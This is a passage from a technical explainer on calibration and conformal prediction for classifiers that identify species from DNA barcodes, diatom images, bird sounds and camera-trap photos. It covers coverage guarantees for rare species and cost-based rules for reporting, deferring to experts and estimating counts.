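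The guarantee is weaker because the comparisons involve five different classifiers, which could disagree in unfavourable ways. With *K* equal folds and *n* sequences, coverage is at least

1 − 2α − 2(1 − 1/*K*) / (*n*/*K* + 1).

For 1,000 moths, five folds and α = 0.10, the lower limit on coverage is 1 − 0.20 − 0.008, or about 79%. To guarantee 90%, the agency would have to set α to about 0.046. In practice, coverage is usually close to 1 − α, and the lower limit allows for unusual cases.

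CV+ comes closest to a cross-validation guarantee, but it requires the agency to keep all five classifiers and use them on every new moth. The usual practice is to retrain a final classifier on all the data. If the agency applies a threshold from cross-validation to that classifier, the guarantee holds only under further assumptions about how stable the classifier is.

### What Venn–Abers guarantees

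Venn–Abers prediction comes closer to guaranteeing calibration itself, and Manokhin and Grønhaug include it among the methods that are valid for any exchangeable data. It gives each identification two probabilities, one calculated as if the identification were wrong and the other as if it were right. A theorem shows that the probability matching the true outcome is perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example, that probability is 0.82 if the identification is wrong and 0.91 if it is right.

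To see why, we can add the new moth to the held-out data with its true outcome. Isotonic regression groups it with other moths and assigns each of them the fraction of the group that was classified correctly. Because the moths are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any member of the group, so its chance of being classified correctly equals that fraction. The impossibility theorem for one-to-one corrections doesn't apply because isotonic regression maps different scores to the same probability.

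However, nobody knows which of the two probabilities to use until the true species is known, and the single number that users calculate from the pair, 0.83 in that example, has no exact guarantee. This hardly matters when many held-out moths share the score, because the two probabilities are then almost equal. The guarantee also covers only a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reported species is right, not the rest of the list.

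### Rare species and taxonomic trees

Since 2025, several groups have worked on making prediction sets more useful for rare species. Setting a separate threshold for each species from its own held-out sequences guarantees coverage for each species, but 90% coverage requires at least nine held-out sequences per species. A species with fewer has no finite threshold and has to appear in every prediction set. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, describe the resulting choice between small sets that often miss rare species and sets that are far too large to use. They used two collections of photographs, one with 1,081 plant species and the other with 8,142 classes.

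One of the two solutions divides each species' probability by its share of the training data. If a common species has a probability of 0.62 and makes up 31% of the data, while a rare one has a probability of 0.02 and makes up 0.1%, their adjusted values are 2 and 20, so the rare species ranks first. The overall 90% guarantee still holds because split conformal prediction works with any score. The aim is to raise macro-coverage, the average of the species' coverage rates, which gives rare and common species equal weight.

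The other solution sets each species' threshold between the common one and the species' own. If a species has too few sequences for its own threshold, Ding and colleagues use 1. With a common threshold of 0.92, the halfway point is then 0.96, so the rare species joins the list at a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.08. The guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, although the actual coverage on their data stayed close to 1 − α.

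Neither solution guarantees macro-coverage. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) presents a method that does. It gives every species the same total weight when calculating the threshold, and splits that weight equally among the species' held-out sequences. Each sequence therefore gets half the weight if the species has two, and a hundredth if it has 100. The method also raises the target by the largest weight of any single sequence. With 100 equally weighted species, of which the least sampled has two held-out sequences, that weight is 0.01 / 2 = 0.005, so the agency would aim for 90.5% to guarantee 90%.

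A species with no held-out sequences keeps its share of the weight, and the method treats its score as infinite. If such species have more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% lists include every species. This would happen with the Finnish arthropod library, where 3,025 species (27.5%) have a single sequence, and using that sequence as a reference leaves none to hold out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let the user choose the weights after seeing which species have held-out sequences, so the agency could give these species no weight, but the guarantee would then not cover them. The agency could instead average over genera, which are more likely to have sequences to hold out. Even then, macro-coverage is an average, and coverage for individual species or genera can be well below it.

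Other work uses the taxonomy to shorten the lists. If a list contains every species in a genus, the genus name is enough. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that returns a single group from the tree and another that can return several, which gives smaller sets. Both methods reached their intended coverage on several benchmark datasets. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) also builds its sets from groups at different levels and keeps the usual coverage guarantee. It favours sets with few groups and few classes within them.

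Coverage can change between ranks. If a species list contains the true species, the matching genus list contains the true genus. The genus list can also be right when the species list is wrong, so its coverage is at least as high as the species list's and often higher than intended. *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that lists of computer operating systems calibrated at the lowest level and carried upward had too much coverage at higher levels. With a 90% coverage target, they contained an average of 1.06 families, compared with 0.92 when each level was calibrated separately. An average below 1 means that some lists were empty, which the guarantee allows. Separate calibration can also produce lists that contradict each other, such as a species list that includes a moth whose family is not on the family list.

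Lists at higher ranks appeal to the agency mainly because they can be correct for moths whose species have no reference in the library. A list of library species is always wrong for such a moth, but a list of genera can include its genus. The coverage guarantee extends to these moths only if they are as common in the held-out data as in the traps.

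## Using calibrated probabilities to report, defer and count species

A prediction set gives the agency a list of candidates, but someone still has to decide whether to announce a pest, call in an entomologist or add a moth to the year's totals. Calibrated probabilities help with each of these decisions to a different degree.

### When to report a species

Let *F* be the cost of a false report and *M* the cost of missing a species that is really there. If species A has a probability *p*, reporting it costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and staying silent costs *pM*. Reporting is cheaper when

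(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false report is nine times as bad as a miss, the agency should report species A only when its probability exceeds 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. For a quarantine pest, a miss may be nine times as bad as a false report, which lowers the cut-off to 0.1. The classifier gave species B a probability of 0.23 for the orchard moth, so if B is the pest, the agency should act on it even though the classifier reports A. A calibration test of only the top probability would not have checked that 0.23.

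The rule works only if the probabilities are right. Suppose a classifier gives 100 moths a probability just above 0.9, but only 70 of the names are correct. With costs of 9 and 1, the totals are:

| Decision | Cost if 90 are right | Cost if 70 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Report all 100 | 10 false reports, 90 | 30 false reports, 270 |
| Report none | 90 misses, 90 | 70 misses, 70 |

The agency thinks the two choices cost about the same and reports all 100, which costs 200 more than silence. In general, a decision on the wrong side of the cut-off costs an extra

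(*F* + *M*) × |true share right − cut-off|

per identification, here 10 × 0.2 = 2. Underconfidence is costly too. If the classifier gives 0.70 when 95% of the names are right, the agency stays silent and loses 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per moth. But a probability of 0.99 that should be 0.92 does no harm at a cut-off of 0.9, because the decision is the same.

For any one pair of costs, a cut-off tuned on an uncalibrated score can lead to the same decisions as calibrated probabilities, but calibrated probabilities work for every pair without further tuning. A quarantine officer can use a cut-off of 0.1 and a researcher listing rare species can use 0.9 with the same classifier.

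A rough idea of how much worse one kind of error is than another can be enough to choose between classifiers. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a program that identifies animals in photographs and videos from camera traps, which passing animals trigger. Both versions were tested on raising an alarm when primates came to raid crops at the edge of a Ugandan national park. The new version caught 91 of 96 intrusions with no false alarms. The old one caught 93 but raised 11 false alarms, because it had no category for goats. The new version is therefore the better choice unless a missed intrusion is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

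### "Plausible", "reliable" and the giant muntjac

Somervuo and colleagues call a PROTAX identification "plausible" if its probability is at least 50% and "reliable" if it is at least 90%. Under the cost rule, the 50% cut-off suits a user who considers a false report and a miss equally bad, and the 90% cut-off suits one who considers a false report nine times worse. These cut-offs are conventions that the study doesn't derive from the harm of each error, so a user who weighs the errors differently needs different cut-offs.

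The giant muntjac that PROTAX detected in leech blood had a probability of 43%, which is below both. Reporting it makes sense only if missing the species would do at least a third more harm than a false report, since 0.57 / 0.43 ≈ 1.33. The sambar, another deer in the same study, had 27%, so a miss would have to do 2.7 times as much harm. How harmful a false report would be depends on what it leads to. A probability of 43% may justify setting up a few cameras to look for the muntjac, because that is cheap. A published record could do more damage if it is wrong. Axtner, Crampton-Platt and colleagues (2019), in *An efficient and robust laboratory workflow and tetrapod database*, warn that a false detection could misdirect conservation work worth several hundred thousand dollars. Their example is the ivory-billed woodpecker, for which campaigners sought money and political support on evidence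 that was probably false.

PROTAX's probability also covers only the step from a DNA sequence to a name. Axtner and colleagues count contamination as the other main risk, because stray DNA in the laboratory can match a species perfectly even if no leech in the sample fed on that species. If the name has a probability of 0.95 and there is a 5% chance that the sequence is a contaminant, the probability of a genuine detection is about 0.90.

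Axtner and colleagues repeated the DNA extraction and the PCR for each sample to reduce this risk. In 1,532 leeches from Malaysian Borneo, they made 162 vertebrate detections under a strict acceptance rule and 190 under a lax one. These totals don't show how many of the 28 extra detections are real. If a false report is as bad as a miss, reporting all 28 is better than reporting none when more than 14 are real. If a false report is nine times as bad, at least 26 must be real.

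When no species passes the cut-off, the agency can apply the same rule to the genus, which for the orchard moth has a probability of 0.94. For the leech sequence, the genus would have reached 93% if other muntjac species had shared a further 50% between them. A genus name helps only if the agency would act in the same way for every species in the genus. In the orchard, the harmless species A and the pest B belong to the same genus, so growers couldn't tell from the genus whether they have the pest.

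### Sending doubtful cases to an expert

The agency can also pay an expert to check the name. If a check costs *E*, a wrong name costs *W* and the expert is always right, a check is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*W* > *E*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *E* / *W*.

N'gadi and colleagues tested this kind of division of labour on their 759 taxa of diatoms, which water agencies use to judge the health of rivers. After temperature scaling had roughly halved its calibration error, the network named every image with a probability of at least 0.934 and left the others for a specialist. It handled 66.2% of the test images automatically. For those images, the macro-F1 score was 99.01%, compared with 90.35% for the whole test set. Macro-F1 calculates

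F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false identifications + misses)

for each taxon and then averages the results, so a rare diatom counts as much as a common one. By the formula for checks, a cut-off of 0.934 is right if a wrong name costs about 15 times as much as a check. N'gadi and colleagues instead chose it to achieve a high macro-F1.

These figures don't show how much calibration contributed, because the study gives no result for the same procedure without temperature scaling. Leaving out the least certain names usually improves the rest, whether or not the scores are calibrated. Suppose the agency has 1,000 moths with overconfident scores:

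| Score | Moths | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 475 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 255 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |

With a cut-off of 0.90, the agency accepts 800 names and expects 20 errors, but gets 70. If it first replaces each score with the share of names at that score that are correct, the same cut-off accepts 500 names with 25 errors. It could have accepted the same 500 by raising the cut-off on the original scores to 0.97. Abstaining lowered the error rate from 15% to 5%, while calibration let the agency choose the right cut-off and predict the number of errors.

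Temperature scaling can in principle change which images a network defers, because it can change their order when they are ranked by top probability. For example, one image might have a probability of 0.60 for its top taxon and 0.01 for each of 40 others, while another has 0.55 and 0.45 for just two taxa. The diatom network's temperature of 2.12 lowers the 0.60 to 0.15 but the 0.55 only to 0.52, so the second image now has the higher top probability. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) concludes that such changes are rare and have a negligible effect on accuracy when the share of images classified automatically is held fixed.

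Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found the same in experiments with images and text, where temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. One earlier study had found that calibration could make abstention worse, and another that temperature scaling could improve it. Rabanser and Papernot recommend methods that can reorder the cases, such as combining several models or using more of what the network has learned about each image. They compare classifiers with a perfect ordering, which would accept every correct name before any wrong one. With that ordering, a network that is right for 95% of images, the accuracy N'gadi and colleagues report, could handle 95% of them without error. Some diatoms look too alike for any method to achieve this, but the gap between 66.2% and 95% suggests that a better ranking could save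 the specialists more work than better calibration.

The macro-F1 of 99.01% may also overstate the network's performance. The network deferred every test image of some rare diatoms, including *Aulacoseira ambigua*. This avoids misnaming them, but if the average leaves out taxa with no remaining images, part of the improvement comes from dropping the hardest taxa. N'gadi and colleagues also used the same 2,835 held-out images to choose the network version, fit the temperature and set the cut-off. That is fewer than four images per taxon, so the best cut-off for macro-F1 is uncertain.

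Deferral works less well if the network is confident about its mistakes. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, trained a classifier on camera-trap images of five mammals from two regions of Japan and tested it in a third. In Wakayama, the hardest region, only 59.3% of the names were right. Deferring the least certain half raised this to 81.5%, but would have removed every error if all the wrong names had ranked in that half. The mistakes included hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs that the classifier labelled as sika deer with probabilities of about 0.97 to 0.99. Even a cut-off of 0.95 would let these through. The average error gave little warning of such cases, since the expected calibration error in Wakayama was a fairly low 0.078.

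### Counting without a cut-off

To estimate how many of its moths belong to species B, the agency can add up the probabilities of B for all of them:

expected number of B = Σ *p*_B(*x*),

where the sum runs over all the sequences *x*. If the probabilities are calibrated for B, then 23% of the moths with a probability of 0.23 belong to B, so each of them adds the right amount on average. The sum is also right under a weaker condition, that the average probability of B equals B's share of the moths. Errors in opposite directions may cancel, which would be a serious fault in a report but does no harm to a total. However, the condition concerns B's own probability. Calibration of the top probability doesn't ensure it.

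Suppose the traps contain 400 moths with a probability of 0.95 for species C and 0.05 for A, and 600 with 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. If these probabilities are calibrated, the counts are:

| Method | A | B | C | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number, on average | 380 | 240 | 380 | – |
| Sum of probabilities | 380 | 240 | 380 | 0 |
| Most probable species | 600 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Only names with at least 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 600 |

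With the cut-off, the traps seem to contain a single species. Each name it accepts is likely to be correct, but the moths it leaves out mostly have close relatives or poor references, so the count is biased against them. In the Finnish trap near Oulu, FinPROTAX gave a species a probability above 0.90 four times as often for flies as for wasps, bees and ants. Counting only those names would have made flies look four times as common even if the trap had held equal numbers of both groups. The bias can also create false trends. If new references raise the probabilities for the 600 difficult moths above 0.90 next year, species A and B will seem to have newly arrived in the orchard.

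The sum is only an estimate. If the 600 outcomes are independent, the true number of B will typically differ from 240 by about √(600 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 12. If every probability is 0.05 too high, the estimated count will be too high by 30. This error grows in proportion to the number of moths, whereas chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so calibration matters more in large surveys.

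Somervuo and colleagues used such sums to draw charts of the species in their samples. They ignored probabilities below 0.01 to save computing time. This could matter for fungi, because a sequence whose probability was spread evenly over 200 species would have 0.005 for each and be left out of the species counts. The sums estimate numbers of sequences or clusters. They estimate numbers of animals only if each animal was sequenced separately, as the Greenland insects were.

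Those insects included the two mosquitoes with identical barcodes, *Aedes impiger* and *Aedes nigripes*. If 100 specimens each have a probability of 0.50 of belonging to each species, a cut-off of 0.90 counts none of them, while summing the probabilities gives 50 of each. But if 90 of the 100 are *A. impiger*, the sum is wrong by 40 for each species. The barcode contains no information about the proportions, so the sum only repeats the prior.

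Another way to keep uncertain sequences is to group them without relying on their probabilities. Abrego, Crosier and colleagues (2020), in *Fungal communities decline with urbanization*, accepted PROTAX names with a probability above 90% in a survey of air and soil in and around five Finnish cities. They then compared the other sequences with the named ones, added those that were similar enough to an existing taxon and formed new clusters from the rest. This keeps poorly known fungi in the estimates of diversity. However, the researchers chose similarity limits that made false matches and missed matches equally common, so PROTAX's 90% probability threshold doesn't apply to the names added by similarity.

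A large expected count is weak evidence that a rare species is present. If 10,000 sequences each have a probability of 0.001 of belonging to a species, the expected count is 10. But the sequences may all resemble that species for the same reason, such as a shared relative, and the true count could then easily be zero. To list the species present, the agency should look at the best individual identifications.

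### Calibration of bird sound classifiers

Monitoring by sound produces huge numbers of small probabilities, so small errors add up. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.02 to an absent bird in each of 10,000 short clips, the probabilities sum to 200 expected detections. Several birds may sing at once, so these classifiers estimate separately whether each species is present, and the probabilities for a clip need not sum to one.

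In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) tested four models that each cover more than 9,700 classes: Perch v2, ConvNeXt, AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE. They used BirdSet, which has seven test datasets from field recorders and a smaller validation set called POW, all labelled by experts. They left out the popular BirdNET because its training data overlapped with the test data.

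AudioProtoPNet was the best at ranking recordings, but Perch v2 and ConvNeXt were better calibrated overall. Both were underconfident in every dataset, while the other two models were mostly overconfident. Perch v2's expected calibration error ranged from 1.4% to 22.5% across datasets, but was only 0.9% when the researchers pooled the test data. Pooling probably lowers the error because most species are absent from most places, which adds many easy clips where a probability near zero is right.

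Schwinger and colleagues then tried temperature scaling and Platt scaling. They fitted each correction either once on POW, for use everywhere, or separately for each species on the first ten minutes of each dataset. Their main measure for this comparison was the average probability minus the share of clips that contain the species. It is a signed error in which overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, so it can't show whether a cut-off of 0.9 is safe, but it does measure what matters for expected counts. Some of the results for Platt scaling, in percentage points, were:

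| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | Fitted on POW | Fitted on ten local minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perch v2, UHH | −15.9 | −12.9 | −2.2 |
| AudioProtoPNet, NES | 11.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| AudioProtoPNet, UHH | −1.2 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| BirdMAE, SNE | 15.6 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| ConvNeXt, UHH | −16.1 | −14.8 | −15.5 |

For Perch v2 on UHH, an error of −15.9 means that summing the probabilities would undercount a species by about 16 detections per 100 clips on average, with common species weighted more heavily. A correction using ten minutes of local labels removed most of that error. The same correction barely helped ConvNeXt on UHH, but temperature scaling on the same ten minutes reduced its error to −4.1.

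The correction from POW made AudioProtoPNet ten times worse on UHH. It even worsened the model's error on POW itself, from −6.9 to −17.6. This can happen because the researchers fitted the corrections by minimising log loss, which doesn't necessarily make the average probability right. For counting, an analyst could instead choose the constants so that the probabilities for each species add up to the number of labelled clips containing that species.

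Ten minutes may also be too short for rare birds. A species that doesn't sing in that time provides no positive examples, and the average gives rare species little weight, so the improvements in the table mostly concern common birds. AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE were especially overconfident about rare species at low probabilities, where overconfidence most easily inflates an expected count.

### Camera traps and repeated photographs

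Calibration also varies between image models. Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond accuracy*, trained five types of neural network on European camera-trap images and tested them in the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal. On the Portuguese images, the expected calibration error ranged from 2.4% for the best network to 34.3% for a lightweight one. Using one temperature per network across all three areas cut the error by 38% on average. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the temperatures on the same test images. However, in the more accurate networks, the best temperatures for the three areas were close together. This is more encouraging than the result for bird sounds, where a correction from one dataset could do harm in another.

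A camera often takes several photographs of one animal, and an ecologist wants to count the visit once. Dussert and colleagues compared four ways to combine the predictions from such photographs. Averaging the probabilities made the networks underconfident and gave the worst calibration. Averaging the raw scores before applying the softmax was almost as accurate and by far the best calibrated. Suppose a classifier assigns fox a probability of 0.99 in a clear photograph and 0.60 in a blurred one, with dog as the only alternative. The average probability is 0.80. Averaging the raw scores gives 0.92, because the clear photograph counts for more.

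This may partly explain the results of Magaldi and colleagues, whose program averages its scores over the frames of a video. On about 19,000 videos from Uganda, the expected calibration error was 0.17, mostly from underconfidence. Accuracy was 89% on the largest set of videos, but only six predictions fell into the highest confidence band. A team that accepted only names in that band would have had to check almost everything by hand.

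Summing probabilities can't correct for confident mistakes like those in Wakayama. If the classifier gives each of 100 hares a 0.98 probability of being a sika deer, the sum adds 98 to the expected number of deer and at most two to the expected number of hares. Inoshita and colleagues found lower accuracy in Wakayama with every network type and training method they tried, so a wildlife manager there would need labelled local images to correct the counts.
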